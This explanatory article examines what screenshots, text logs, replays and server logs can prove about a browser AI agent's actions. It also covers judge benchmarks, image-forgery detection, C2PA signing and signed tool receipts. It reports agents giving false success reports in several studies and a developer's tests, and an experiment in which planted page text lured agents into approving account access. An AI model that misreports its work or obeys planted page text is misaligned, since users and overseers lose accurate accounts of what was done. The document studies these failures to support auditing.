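# Screenshots, text logs and session replays as evidence of what an AI agent did in a web browser

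## What records does a browser agent leave, and who makes them?

A browser agent is an AI model that uses browser-control software to read web pages, navigate, click and type. People use browser agents to fill in forms, buy things, collect data and change settings in their online accounts. Often nobody watches the agent work, so anyone who later wants to know what it did has to rely on records: screenshots, a text log of its actions, the agent's own report and perhaps a recording of the session.

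Rules about what an agent may do are a poor substitute for such records. An Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece on agent incidents of 2026 argues that a security team can usually state an agent's permissions but may still be unable to prove what the agent did. This lack of proof matters most when two parties disagree about what happened.

### A disputed cancellation

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel her monthly subscription to a video-streaming site, where she is already signed in. The agent opens the account page, works through the cancellation screens and reports that it has cancelled the subscription. It attaches a screenshot of a confirmation page. The company that runs the agent keeps a log, which includes a click on the "Cancel subscription" button. A month later, the streaming site charges her card again.

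The customer, the company behind the agent and the streaming site can now disagree about at least four things.

- Did the agent click the button, or does the log contain a click that never took place?
- If it clicked, did the site accept the cancellation? A further step may have remained, such as a password prompt or a link in an e-mail.
- Was it this agent? The customer, someone in her household or another program could have used the same account, and could have renewed the subscription the next day.
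- Did anything go missing from the record, such as an error message, or a second visit to the account page?

### The loop

The agent works in a loop, and each record is made at a particular point in it. The model decides what to do next. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the decision in the browser and usually writes the record. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent, including the harness, and normally holds the records the harness writes. In the example, the operator is the company that sells the assistant. A customer who runs an agent on her own laptop is her own operator and holds the records herself.

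OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes a five-step loop. The operator's program sends the model a task, and the model returns one or more actions. The harness runs them in order, then sends the model a screenshot of the updated screen. This repeats until the model returns no more actions, and any text it returns at that point is its final answer. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes much the same loop for web pages and specifies that the operator's application, not Anthropic, runs every call.

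For the cancellation, the harness first gives the model a view of the account page, which can be a screenshot or text. In Anthropic's tool, a screenshot covers the viewport, the part of the page currently in the window. For the text view, the browser derives an accessibility tree from the DOM (document object model), its internal structure for the page. The tree is a list of headings, links, buttons and form fields, originally meant for screen readers. Anthropic's tool gives each element in the list a tag such as "ref_5", so that the model can specify which one to click. By default the list includes only visible elements, and Anthropic tells developers to cap it at 50,000 characters. A line at the bottom of the page about confirming by e-mail could easily be missing from both views.

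The model then typically writes a sentence about what it is going to do and adds a structured request, such as a left click on a given element. Both go into the transcript, the saved text of the run.

The harness then performs the click and writes a result, which in Anthropic's documentation is a short line such as "Clicked element ref_5." The operator's software writes this line, not the website or the model. For a related tool that controls a whole desktop, Anthropic's *Computer use tool* page allows a bare "OK" as the result of most actions.

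The skeleton harness that Anthropic publishes for developers to fill in shows how a log can record a click that never happened. Its click function returns the word "clicked" and the element's tag without contacting a browser, and its screenshot function returns a placeholder image. Anthropic's servers check that each result has the right form, but they have no view of the browser and so cannot check that a click took place. Nobody would deploy the skeleton as it stands, but a harness with a bug in its click function could produce the same log without anyone being dishonest.

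The record may also contain fewer screenshots than actions. The model can request several actions in one turn, such as a click, some typing and a press of the Enter key, and Anthropic notes that the harness need not return a screenshot after each. A cancellation that ran through three screens might leave a screenshot of only the last one.

Finally, the model stops requesting actions and sends the user a report. This is the record the user reads, and it deserves the most suspicion. Anthropic warns developers that its model Claude sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded without explicitly checking the results.

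Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, ran the test website himself, so he could compare the agents' final reports with what the server had done. Text planted on a page lured agents into approving a third party's access to an account, and in 53 runs the server refused the approval. In two of those 53 runs, the agent still reported in its final answer that the access had gone through. The refusal page in this scenario was vague, with only a message that the review could not be completed. In a second scenario, the refusal page stated plainly that the registration had failed, and every final answer reported the failure correctly. The accuracy of an agent's report therefore seems to depend a good deal on how clearly the site words its pages.

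Researchers who evaluate agents call the saved sequence a trajectory. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, define it as

T = {o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ₋₁, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ}

where each oᵢ is an observation of the browser (a screenshot, the DOM and the accessibility tree), rᵢ is the model's reasoning and aᵢ is the action it chose. The next observation follows from the last one and the action: oᵢ₊₁ = B(oᵢ, aᵢ), with B standing for the software that drives the browser. The notation is handy, and it also shows a limit. The streaming site's own database, where the subscription is either active or cancelled, appears nowhere in T. It affects the trajectory only through what the site chooses to display.

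### Records made beside the loop

Three further records can arise while the loop runs, none of them necessary for the agent to work.

A network trace lists the requests that the browser sent to websites and the responses it received. It can include information that the page does not display. *Tracing*, part of the documentation for Playwright, a widely used tool for controlling browsers, gives the example of a failed checkout. The page displayed "Payment processing failed", while the console, the browser's running list of technical messages, contained the server's error message that the card number was missing. For the cancellation, a trace could contain the site's response to the click. But someone must first turn on recording. Playwright writes a trace only after a command to start one. In Anthropic's tool, the function for reading network requests is off by default, and its entries begin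 only when the automation software attaches to the tab.

A session replay is a recording or reconstruction of the session that a reviewer can watch or run again. Some replays contain only moving images, such as the GIFs of browser interactions saved by Anthropic's Chrome integration for Claude Code. Others include much more data. Playwright's *Trace viewer*, for example, shows a film strip of the session, DOM snapshots from before, during and after each action, the exact point of each click, and network requests with their contents.

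The server log is the only record made on the website's side. The streaming site writes to it when a request arrives, whether or not the agent's operator keeps any records. In Hossen's experiment, the equivalent was a completion event that the server recorded each time it performed an approval, and this record exposed the two false reports. A server log can therefore corroborate or contradict the operator's records, if the site is willing to produce it.

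### Who writes, alters and holds each record

| Record | When it arises | Who writes it | Who can change it afterwards | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | When the harness captures a view of the page | Harness, from the browser's display | Operator | Operator; the model's provider may have a copy |
| DOM or accessibility-tree snapshot | At the same step, as text | Harness, from the browser's data | Operator | Operator; the model's provider may have a copy of any text sent to the model |
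| Action log | After each action | Harness | Operator | Operator |
| Model's own account | At each turn and in the final answer | Model; the harness saves the text | Operator, in the saved copy | Operator; the provider may have a copy; the user sees the final answer |
| Network trace | During the session, with recording on | Browser-control software | Operator | Operator |
| Session replay | During the session, with recording on | Recording software | Operator | Operator |
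| Server log | When a request reaches the site | Website | Website | Website |

The operator can change the record in every row except the last, though copies held by the model's provider are a partial exception. According to Anthropic's documentation, the browser session stays in the operator's environment, but the screenshots, page text and tab information that the harness returns become part of the request to Anthropic, which handles them under its retention rules or a customer's zero-retention arrangement. A surviving copy would show whether the operator later altered a screenshot, but not whether the harness sent a wrong one originally.

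The table separates things that software often stores together. Stagehand, a framework for browser automation, logs the method, parameters, result and time of each action. Browser Use's *Output Format* describes a fuller record from an open-source agent framework, with a single history object that contains the visited addresses, screenshots, executed actions and errors alongside the model's outputs and "thoughts". A reader of that object has to work out which entries come from software that observed the browser and which are the model's own account of what it did. For example, the software might record "clicked cancel", while the next line, "the subscription is now cancelled", may be the model's claim.

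### Four tests

A record can be sound in one respect and useless in another, so four separate tests work better than asking whether it is reliable overall.

**Accuracy** means the record was true when the harness, the model or the website wrote it. **Integrity** means it has not changed since. **Completeness** means everything that happened was recorded and kept. **Attribution** means the record shows which agent acted and whose agent it was.

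A record can be inaccurate even if nobody has altered it. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), a draft specification for tamper-evident agent logs, acknowledges that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a log that passes verification. Similarly, if the operator's harness recorded a click on "Cancel subscription" that never happened, the log would pass an integrity check as long as nobody changed it afterward.

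The accuracy of a log entry depends on what it records. "Clicked element ref_5" may be true even if the subscription has not been cancelled. Anyone who treats the click as evidence of the cancellation is making an inference about how the streaming site responds to clicks, which the log does not support by itself.

A record can be incomplete even when every remaining line is true and unaltered. For example, Playwright's test runner has a setting that records a trace of every run and then deletes the traces of successful ones. This is sensible for a developer hunting bugs. Applied to browser agents, the same policy would delete the trace needed in the cancellation case, because the run ended in reported success and the problem appeared a month later.

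The website's evidence is otherwise strong, but it is weakest at showing who acted. A browser agent that works in a signed-in session sends its requests as the user, and as Hossen describes, they reach the site as part of an ordinary valid session. The streaming site's log could accurately record that someone cancelled at 14:02 and renewed at 14:09 without showing which action was the agent's and which was the customer's. The network address may help if the browser ran on the operator's machines, but it is little use if it ran on her laptop. Infosecurity Magazine points to another form of the problem inside companies, where some agents run under shared service accounts or borrowed user credentials.

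### Hashes and signatures

Two cryptographic tools can help check a record's integrity and attribution. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. According to the *message digest* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different hash. If the customer had received the log's hash on the day of the cancellation, she could have it recomputed a month later to see whether the file had changed. If the only copy of the hash is stored with the log on the operator's disk, whoever edits the log can also replace the hash.

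A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone can check with the matching public key. According to NIST's *digital signature*, a properly implemented signature provides evidence of the data's origin and integrity, and makes it hard for the signer to deny having signed. But the signature links the data only to a key, so someone still has to establish whose key it is. Stone acknowledges that in his format the key in the file is self-asserted. An operator can also sign a false log, so a valid signature doesn't prove that the contents are true.

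### The developers' claim

In 2026, developers of audit tools have argued that the usual records of agent activity are weak evidence. Stone writes in *Building Auditable AI Agents with Conduit* that a browser agent typically leaves logs, "plaintext files that anyone can edit after the fact", and perhaps screenshots, "which can be fabricated". Conduit is his own product, a browser library that hashes and signs its action log. Arkforge, in *Why Your AI Agent Needs Cryptographic Proof*, and Swami, in *AI agents can run shell commands*, make the same complaint about AI agents' logs in general, and each then presents their own tool.

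These people have a remedy to promote, and Stone's post gives no case in which an operator altered a log. Still, the claim is largely right about the files themselves. A plain text log contains nothing that would reveal an edit, and a screenshot is an image supplied by the harness with no independent proof that it is genuine. But "anyone" is too strong, because editing the log requires write access to the place where the operator keeps it, which the customer and the streaming site would not normally have. The operator does have it, and in the cancellation dispute the operator is also the party whose agent may have failed.

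The claim is incomplete, however. Editing a log is a failure of integrity and fabricating a screenshot is a failure of accuracy, but the customer could be charged again even if neither happened. If the site's last screen had a second button below the edge of the window and the agent never scrolled down to it, her subscription would still be running even though the screenshot was genuine and the log was unedited.

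## What can a screenshot prove?

A genuine, unedited screenshot proves that a browser displayed certain pixels in one visible area at one moment. In a dispute over whether an agent cancelled a customer's streaming subscription, it would prove that the agent's screen showed a page with the words "Your subscription has been cancelled". The customer wants to know whether the site will stop charging her card, and to infer that from the screenshot, she has to assume a good deal about how the site works.

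### What an honest screenshot leaves out

A screenshot may leave out the parts of a page outside the window, such as a second button further down. Some tools can capture the full length of a page, but a collapsed section or a box with its own scroll bar may still hide text.

A screenshot also leaves out states that exist only in the DOM. A button that looks grey may be disabled or just styled that way. A closed drop-down menu shows only the selected option, and a page can contain an error message that only screen readers pick up. A DOM snapshot from the same moment would usually reveal these details, which is a good reason to save one with each screenshot.

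A page can also show a change that the site's database hasn't recorded, and neither the screenshot nor the DOM contains that database. Some web pages display a success message as soon as the user clicks, before the server has replied, to feel faster. If the server then rejects the request, the page corrects itself a second or two later. A genuine screenshot taken in that interval would show the wrong subscription status.

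Timing can also cause screenshots to miss events. A warning that appears for three seconds can fall between two captures, especially if the harness runs several actions before taking the next one. Screenshots also can't show anything that happens after the last capture, so one taken at 14:02 would look just as convincing if a renewal followed at 14:09.

A screenshot may not show whose account the agent was using. A viewport capture excludes the browser's address bar, and many sites identify the signed-in user only by a small profile icon. If a customer and her husband each had a subscription and the agent cancelled his instead of hers, the confirmation page might look the same.

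### How often the gaps matter

Some evidence comes from research on judges, the people or models that decide from the record whether an agent completed its task. In *RMSWeb*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small web agents and tested them on WebTailBench, a set of 609 tasks on live websites. The benchmark's own judge is a model that relies mainly on screenshots and keeps only a limited number of them. The researchers reviewed every run this judge had marked as a failure and identified the ones that had succeeded.

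In about 42% of these wrongly failed runs, the screenshots could not confirm success because the facts behind the agent's answer appeared only in the DOM. In about 37%, the full series of screenshots proved success, but the judge overlooked part of it. In the remaining 21% or so, the judge reasoned incorrectly, such as by inventing a requirement. One agent, for example, had searched correctly for a booking and found none available, which the benchmark's rules treat as success.

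These percentages are less reliable than they look. Liu and colleagues do not report how many wrongly failed runs they found or who re-examined them, so 42% could mean hundreds of runs or a handful. They also had a stake in the result, because their agent reads the DOM as well as the screen and they used the check to justify scoring it with a different judge. They describe the new judge as using the agent's final answer and the last four screenshots. They call it DOM-aware, but some of the DOM evidence may reach it only through the agent's own account of what it read.

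More importantly for the cancellation, they re-examined only the runs that had been judged failures, so their check could not have found the case that worries the customer, in which the screenshots look like success but the task failed.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, studied both failures judged as successes and successes judged as failures, but on phones rather than in browsers. They collected 931 recorded runs by four agents in 68 Android apps, and graduate students labelled each run a success or a failure. The researchers then applied five judging methods to the same runs, once with GPT-5-mini as the underlying model and once with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They took the runs that at least four of the five methods got wrong and sorted them by the cause of the error.

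| Error class | What the judges did | True outcome | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-frame anchoring | Relied on the final screenshot and missed earlier proof | Success | 12 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar success state | Applied a stricter standard than the task did | Success | 9 | 4 |
| Invisible state change | Missed a change that was not evident in any screenshot | Success | 7 | 1 |
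| Verification gap | Found no image that confirmed an important action | Success | 2 | 1 |
| Surface UI match | Accepted a screen that only resembled success | Failure | 8 | 17 |
| Partial completion | Overlooked an unfinished part of the task | Failure | 5 | 27 |
| Constraint violation | Overlooked a condition such as "nearest" | Failure | 5 | 27 |
| Total | | | 48 | 78 |

In one example of an invisible state change, an agent added songs to a playing queue through a menu but never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed the result. In an example of a surface UI match, an agent had to find the cheapest one-way flight from Hong Kong to London. The judges saw a results page with the right cities and date and passed the run, although the agent had never identified the cheapest flight.

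In the partial completion most similar to the cancellation, a note-taking app displayed the right file name and text, so the judges concluded that the agent had created the note. But the agent had not saved it, so the file did not exist.

Invisible state changes account for only seven of the 48 errors with GPT-5-mini and one of the 78 with Qwen. These counts are only weak evidence that the pictures usually contain what a careful reader needs, because the students who supplied the correct answers worked from the same recordings, along with the actions and the agent's reasoning. A change that left no trace on the screen and that the students also missed would not appear in the table. AndroidWorld, one of the benchmarks in the collection, has scripts that inspect the device itself, and these agreed with the human labels in 94.6% of cases. Wang and colleagues treat the labels as the truth, but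 the scripts may have been right in some of the remaining cases.

The two papers' findings about the DOM also conflict somewhat. When Wang and colleagues added the phone's list of interface elements to the three screenshots they gave a judge, its accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points with Qwen and fell by 0.4 with GPT-5-mini. Accuracy would probably have risen more if the structural data held the only proof as often as the 42% in *RMSWeb* suggests. The difference may arise because a phone's element list mostly repeats what is on its small screen, while a web page's DOM can contain much text that never scrolled into view. The *RMSWeb* result is therefore probably more relevant to browser agents, despite its missing sample size.

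### Ways to make a false one

The screenshots discussed so far were all genuine. False ones can arise in several ways, which differ in the traces they leave.

A screenshot can be a real capture of a page that someone altered beforehand. Common desktop browsers include tools that let a user change a page's text on their own screen, and browser-control software can do this automatically. The change never reaches the website.

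Someone can also build an imitation of the site's confirmation page and take a screenshot of it. The operator may be the victim of such an imitation. If an agent followed a link to a fraudulent copy of the streaming site, it would save an unaltered screenshot of a page that the real site never produced.

Someone can also fake the image itself by editing a real screenshot to change "pending" to "cancelled" or by using an image generator to create the whole page.

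Detection software can detect only edited or generated images, because it relies on traces that editing or generation leaves in the pixels. A screenshot of an altered or imitation page has no such traces, since the browser rendered the whole page normally. Anyone who controls the browser can therefore produce a misleading screenshot that this software won't detect.

The operator has the easiest access to these methods, but others also have a motive to use them. A customer who forgot to cancel could fake a confirmation page to get her money back. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) cites a news report about shoppers who allegedly sent in AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds. The shopping platforms said they could not tell whether the pictures were AI-generated.

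### Can people or software spot a fake?

The experiments described here all used financial documents, photographs or identity papers, not screenshots of web pages. Their error rates show roughly how hard the problem is, but can't be taken as the rates for browser records.

In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents edit 47 genuine PDFs, including bank statements and pay stubs. The agents replaced the holder's name, address and account identifiers with those of three invented loan applicants and left the amounts, dates, fonts and layout unchanged, producing 134 forged files. Three experienced underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's package without any warning that it contained forgeries.

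The reviewers returned 132 judgements, of which 115 were "Clear". In 14 (10.6%), the reviewer raised a concern that traced back to a real edit. All 14 concerns were about mismatched identifiers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of one statement. Whenever a reviewer thought something looked wrong, like an uneven background or a line of transactions that seemed cropped, the genuine document had the same feature.

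The 10.6% figure deserves little weight. The study had three reviewers, each paid a flat $25 or $30 for more than 40 files. It included no genuine packages, so nobody can tell how often the same reviewers would have suspected an honest applicant. It also comes from Scam.ai, a company that develops fraud-detection products. The results for different kinds of contradiction are more informative. Reviewers raised a supported concern in 9 of 23 judgements when a file contradicted itself, in 5 of 78 when the contradiction was between files, and in none of 31 when the researchers' checks found no contradiction. A screenshot of a confirmation page on its own gives a reviewer very little to compare. If she also had the site's e-mails and the customer's card statement, she could at least check the plan name, the price and the dates.

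Tan and colleagues tested whether people could tell real photographs from generated ones. They gathered 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer disputes, including pictures of receipts, and had six image generators make a counterpart of each. The 136 lay participants classified 64.8% of the images correctly. For the two most convincing generators, their accuracy was about the same as guessing, at 48.5% for Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51.0% for Flux-2-Max.

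The four AI models that took the same test didn't call any of the 200 genuine photographs fake, but they caught, on average, only 5.9% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. A picture that passes their check is therefore only slightly more likely to be genuine. If a reviewer thinks a picture is equally likely to be genuine or made by that generator, and a model finds nothing wrong with it, the chance that it is genuine rises from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.941), or 51.5%, because all of the genuine pictures and 94.1% of the fakes would pass. A model flagging a picture as fake would be much stronger evidence, since none of the genuine photographs were flagged, but it would rarely happen.

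People and models mostly made errors on different images, so combining their judgments should work somewhat better than using either alone. Adding a second model helps less, because the four models' errors were strongly correlated.

Specialised detectors are more sensitive, though text documents cause them difficulty. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, ran six detectors on AI-generated versions of 545 photographed documents and of an equal number of ordinary photographs. They set each detector's threshold so that it correctly passed 95% of the real images. The best of the six, a detector called DDA, then caught 72.7% of the generated ordinary photographs but 59.4% of the generated documents. The weakest caught about 5% of the documents. Averaged over the six, the AUC fell by about seven percentage points on documents. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability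 that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image.)

If a document were equally likely to be real or fake, a pass from DDA would raise the chance that it is genuine to about 70%, since 95% of the real ones and 40.6% of the fakes would pass. That is a real improvement over the general-purpose models but far from proof, and the estimate holds only if the detector works as well on the disputed picture as it did in the experiment.

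For a browser screenshot, that assumption is doubtful. Fu and colleagues excluded screenshots, reasoning that developers train most detectors on camera images and that a different kind of image would confuse the comparison. They also found that the traces of generation in documents are uneven and easier to detect where there is more text. One detector, B-Free, caught about 43% of fakes from regions without text and 53% from regions with a medium amount. A confirmation page is often one sentence on a blank background, so a fake one would presumably be harder to detect than a fake full invoice.

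More encouragingly, *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports that its new detector was 95.77% accurate on images from GPT-Image-2, a generator that makes older detectors less reliable. That figure comes from the detector's own developers, and accuracy alone doesn't show how often the detector would flag a real image as fake.

The difficulty of forging identity documents with generative models gives little reason to think screenshots are hard to forge. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) argues that people may overestimate the threat from forgery, because the publicly available generators he tested could imitate the look of an identity document but failed to reproduce its structural and forensic features. Issuers include those features to make forgery hard, and an ordinary web page has nothing comparable.

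### What a signed image would add

One can record an image's origin when the image is made, instead of inspecting its pixels afterwards. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a specification for doing this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the specification's basic unit is the manifest, a set of signed statements about where an image came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved.

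A camera or program that follows the specification computes a hash of the image, puts it in the manifest with the other statements and signs the result with a private key. A certificate links the key to its holder. Anyone who receives the file can use software called a validator to check whether the image and the manifest still match the signature.

For a browser agent, the harness or the browser would have to sign each screenshot when capturing it. If the operator later changed "pending" to "cancelled" in the image, the signature would no longer match. Signatures would also help distinguish the operator's screenshots from pictures a customer made, provided the operator signed all of its own.

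However, a missing manifest proves nothing. Signing is optional, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that re-encoding and most uploads remove the manifest. Taking a screenshot also loses it, so if someone photographs a damaged parcel with a camera that signs its images and then takes a screenshot of the photo, the screenshot has no manifest.

A valid signature on a screenshot, like one on a log, does not show that the contents are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes the same point about the statements in a manifest. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) adds that someone may have put arbitrary statements in the manifest at the start, or added them later by signing the file again. If a harness captured an altered or imitation page, it would still sign the screenshot, and the signature would be valid.

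Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera through a firmware update, with the stated aim of protecting people from falsified images. In September 2025, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported an experiment by Adam Horshack, who owned two of these cameras and had activated the function on only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic with the words "Hacked by Horshack!" and moved the memory card to the signing camera. There he selected the picture as the first layer of a multiple exposure, and the camera signed an image it had not taken.

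PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack then generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw format and got the camera to sign it by the same route. The signed file was an exact digital copy of the AI-generated image, and it passed validation. Nikon suspended the service, and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported the company's announcement that it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

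Revocation did not fully solve the problem. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, checked a signed AI image from this camera after Nikon had revoked the certificate. Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while a second validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. Horshack had published what he was doing, so the pug image probably misled only software, but a dishonest operator would not disclose the forgery.

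The multiple-exposure flaw was a bug in one camera, but a camera without it can also photograph a screen. Its signature then correctly certifies a photograph of whatever the screen displayed. Software that signs browser screenshots always has this limitation, because a screenshot is an image of what the browser displayed.

Golaszewski and colleagues found weaknesses in the specification itself that would matter in a billing dispute. The signed data doesn't refer to the trusted timestamp, so someone can replace the timestamp without breaking the signature. The date that a validator displays may therefore not settle whether the customer cancelled before or after a renewal. The specification also lets a device leave parts of a file unprotected. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone did this with the location data, and the researchers inserted a false location that a validator displayed without a warning.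 A screenshot's web address would be just as exposed if the software left it unprotected.

Signatures can also stop validating over time. An image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot programme passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it for legal evidence yet. They say that version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns.

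### The confirmation screenshot in the subscription dispute

If the harness and the page were both genuine, the customer's screenshot accurately records what the streaming site displayed, but it doesn't prove what the site's database contained, whatever the wording of the message. The screenshot still has some value against the company, which would have to explain why its site told her the subscription had ended. The exact wording matters a great deal here. "Your plan ends on 3 November" describes the account, whereas "We've received your request" could still leave a further step that the agent never took.

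The image file alone can't establish the screenshot's integrity. Because the agent attached the screenshot to its report, the customer has had a copy since the day of the cancellation. If the operator later produced a different version, she could show the discrepancy. But her copy can't show that the screenshot was genuine when she received it, and the operator can't tell from the image whether she has edited it since.

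The main weakness of a genuine confirmation screenshot is that it is incomplete. Signing it would not help with screens the harness did not capture, since, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out, cryptographic checks cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. The operator could close part of this gap with little effort by having the agent reload the account page after the confirmation and take another screenshot. The second screenshot would normally reflect what the server had stored, so it would reveal whether the success message had appeared too early, but it would not show a renewal the next day.

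The screenshot is weakest as evidence of who acted. Anyone signed in to the account could have reached the same page, so the image does not show whether the agent, the customer or her husband pressed the button. An e-mail address on the page would at least identify the account. A confirmation number would help more, because the site could use it to find when the request arrived and in which session. The evidence would then come from the site's server log, and the screenshot would mainly help locate the right entry.

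## What can a text log prove?

A text log can show the order in which the harness ran an agent's actions and what each one returned. Screenshots often miss this, because a harness may take only one after several actions. In the dispute over the cancelled subscription, a log could show that the agent opened the account page twice, or that an error appeared between the click on "Cancel subscription" and the confirmation. But the log usually also contains the model's own descriptions of its work, which are much weaker evidence than the entries around them.

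### What the harness did and what the model claimed

Suppose the log contains these three lines:

1. Model requests a left click on ref_5.
2. Harness returns "Clicked element ref_5".
3. Model writes "I have cancelled your subscription".

A click request in a text log proves only that the model generated the request. The result is the harness's record that it performed the click, so a log that includes requests but omits results can't show that any of the actions took place.

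The model's sentence about the subscription is a claim. The model sees only what the harness sends back, and it can write the same sentence when that material doesn't support it. The sentence has no basis unless the harness returned something like a confirmation page, and in that case the saved copy of the page is better evidence than the model's description of it.

A log line written by the harness can be wrong too, as in Anthropic's skeleton code, which returns "clicked" without contacting a browser. A developer can find that bug by testing the click function, but can't test a model's sentence the same way, since the model may word its next report differently.

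The model's sentences still help show what the agent was trying to do. If the model wrote "I'll cancel the plan on this profile" while the agent was signed in to the husband's account, that sentence would help explain how the wrong subscription ended, but it would be weak evidence that either subscription had ended.

### A login that the agent undid

A developer who tests browser agents published a run in which readers can compare the agent's actions, reasons and final report with the page itself. The agent, which used Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B, had to sign in to quotes.toscrape.com, a practice website. The run would count as a success if the page showed a "Logout" link in place of the earlier "Login" link when the agent stopped. The developer chose this test beforehand and never showed it to the agent.

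| Step | Action | Model's reason or report | Page afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type in element 2 | It needs to enter the username | Not signed in |
| 2 | Type in element 3 | It needs to enter the password | Not signed in |
| 3 | Click element 4, the login button | Username and password are in place | Signed in, "Logout" link visible |
| 4 | Click element 1, the "Logout" link | The "Logout" link indicates a successful login | Signed out, "Login" link visible |
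| End | None | "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." | Signed out |

The model's reasoning at step 4 was right. The site shows a "Logout" link only to signed-in users, so the agent had finished and should have stopped, but it clicked the link. In its final report, the agent correctly described the new page as having a "Login" link but drew the wrong conclusion from it. No error message or timeout appeared during the run.

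Someone reading the actions would have caught the failure, as long as the log identified what the agent clicked. "Click 1" doesn't identify the link, because the first element was "Login" before the agent signed in and "Logout" afterwards. The harness has to save the list of elements with each action, or at least the label of the element the agent clicked.

With that information, the action log was a very good guide to the outcome. In 81 runs across three models, all without developer interference with the page, every success took three steps and ended with a click on the login button, while every false report of success took four steps and ended with a click on "Logout".

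The developer also ran versions with deliberate disruptions. Over all 190 runs, the pattern had five exceptions. In three, the agent clicked "Logout" but a box the developer had placed over the page blocked the click, so the agent stayed signed in. In the other two, the agent stopped at the right step but the developer had already ended its session. The log listed the agent's actions accurately in all five, but those actions didn't have their usual effect.

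With the Llama model, the failure occurred in 34 of 89 runs, and the rate in individual sessions ranged from 10% to 60%. After the developer added three links at the top of the page, so that "Logout" was no longer the first element, the failure did not occur in any of the 26 runs. The agent had probably not learned when to stop, and the harmful link was just no longer where the agent tended to click.

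Nobody can now repeat the measurement on the same service, because Groq, which hosted the model, has withdrawn it. The developer wrote the harness and the success checks alone, and no one else has run them.

### How often do agents report success falsely?

The same developer ran four tasks 20 times each with two other models, Mistral Small and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The counts below show how many runs the agent failed but reported as successful.

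| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Add elements until there are a set number | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Operate controls that change on the page | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete elements until one remains | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

That makes 91 false reports in 160 runs. Five more runs reached the step limit without a conclusion. No agent reported failure in any of the 160 runs, so the user could not have told from the final answers which runs had worked.

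I would not treat 91 in 160 as a general error rate. On one task, 39 of 40 runs failed, possibly because the hidden success condition required something that the instructions did not make clear. The four small tasks also cover little of what people ask browser agents to do.

The exception came when the developer cleared the cookies halfway through the login task. Mistral Small identified the returned login page and correctly reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. This fits Hossen's finding that agents reported failures correctly when the refusal page was explicit. The customer's agent would get no such cue from an unseen second button on the streaming site.

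These figures all concern false claims about outcomes. They do not measure how often an agent claims to have made a click it never made, a separate kind of error that is much easier to check with a log.

### Checking the model's claims against receipts

Software can catch invented actions by comparing the model's claims with the harness's record before the user sees those claims. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes one such system, NABAOS. Each time the model requests a tool, such as an e-mail search, the harness runs it and writes a signed receipt. The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's ID, but not the signing key.

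| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| ID | A unique identifier for the call |
| Tool name | For example, "email_search" |
| Input hash | A hash of the tool's inputs |
| Output hash | A hash of everything the tool returned |
| Result count | The number of results |
| Facts | Values that the harness extracts from the output, such as names, prices and dates |
| Timestamp and duration | When the call took place and how long it took |
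| Signature | A value computed from the ID, tool name, two hashes and timestamp with a secret key |

The model then writes its answer and tags every factual claim with the type of evidence behind it and the ID of the receipt it relies on. Basu takes the types from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge. A checking program treats each type differently:

- For a claim taken directly from a tool, such as "Alice sent you three emails", it finds the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the number and names.
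- For a claim of absence, such as "you have no emails from Alice", it checks that the result count is zero.
- For a claim attributed to an outside source, it checks that the agent fetched that source.
- For an inference, such as "Alice seems worried", it checks only that the underlying facts exist, in this case that there are emails from Alice.
- It flags any claim without evidence as impossible to verify.

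Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated agent responses in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. He left 600 correct and inserted errors of six types into the other 1,200, with 200 responses for each type.

| Inserted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Claim that a search found nothing when it had results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
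| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| Source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

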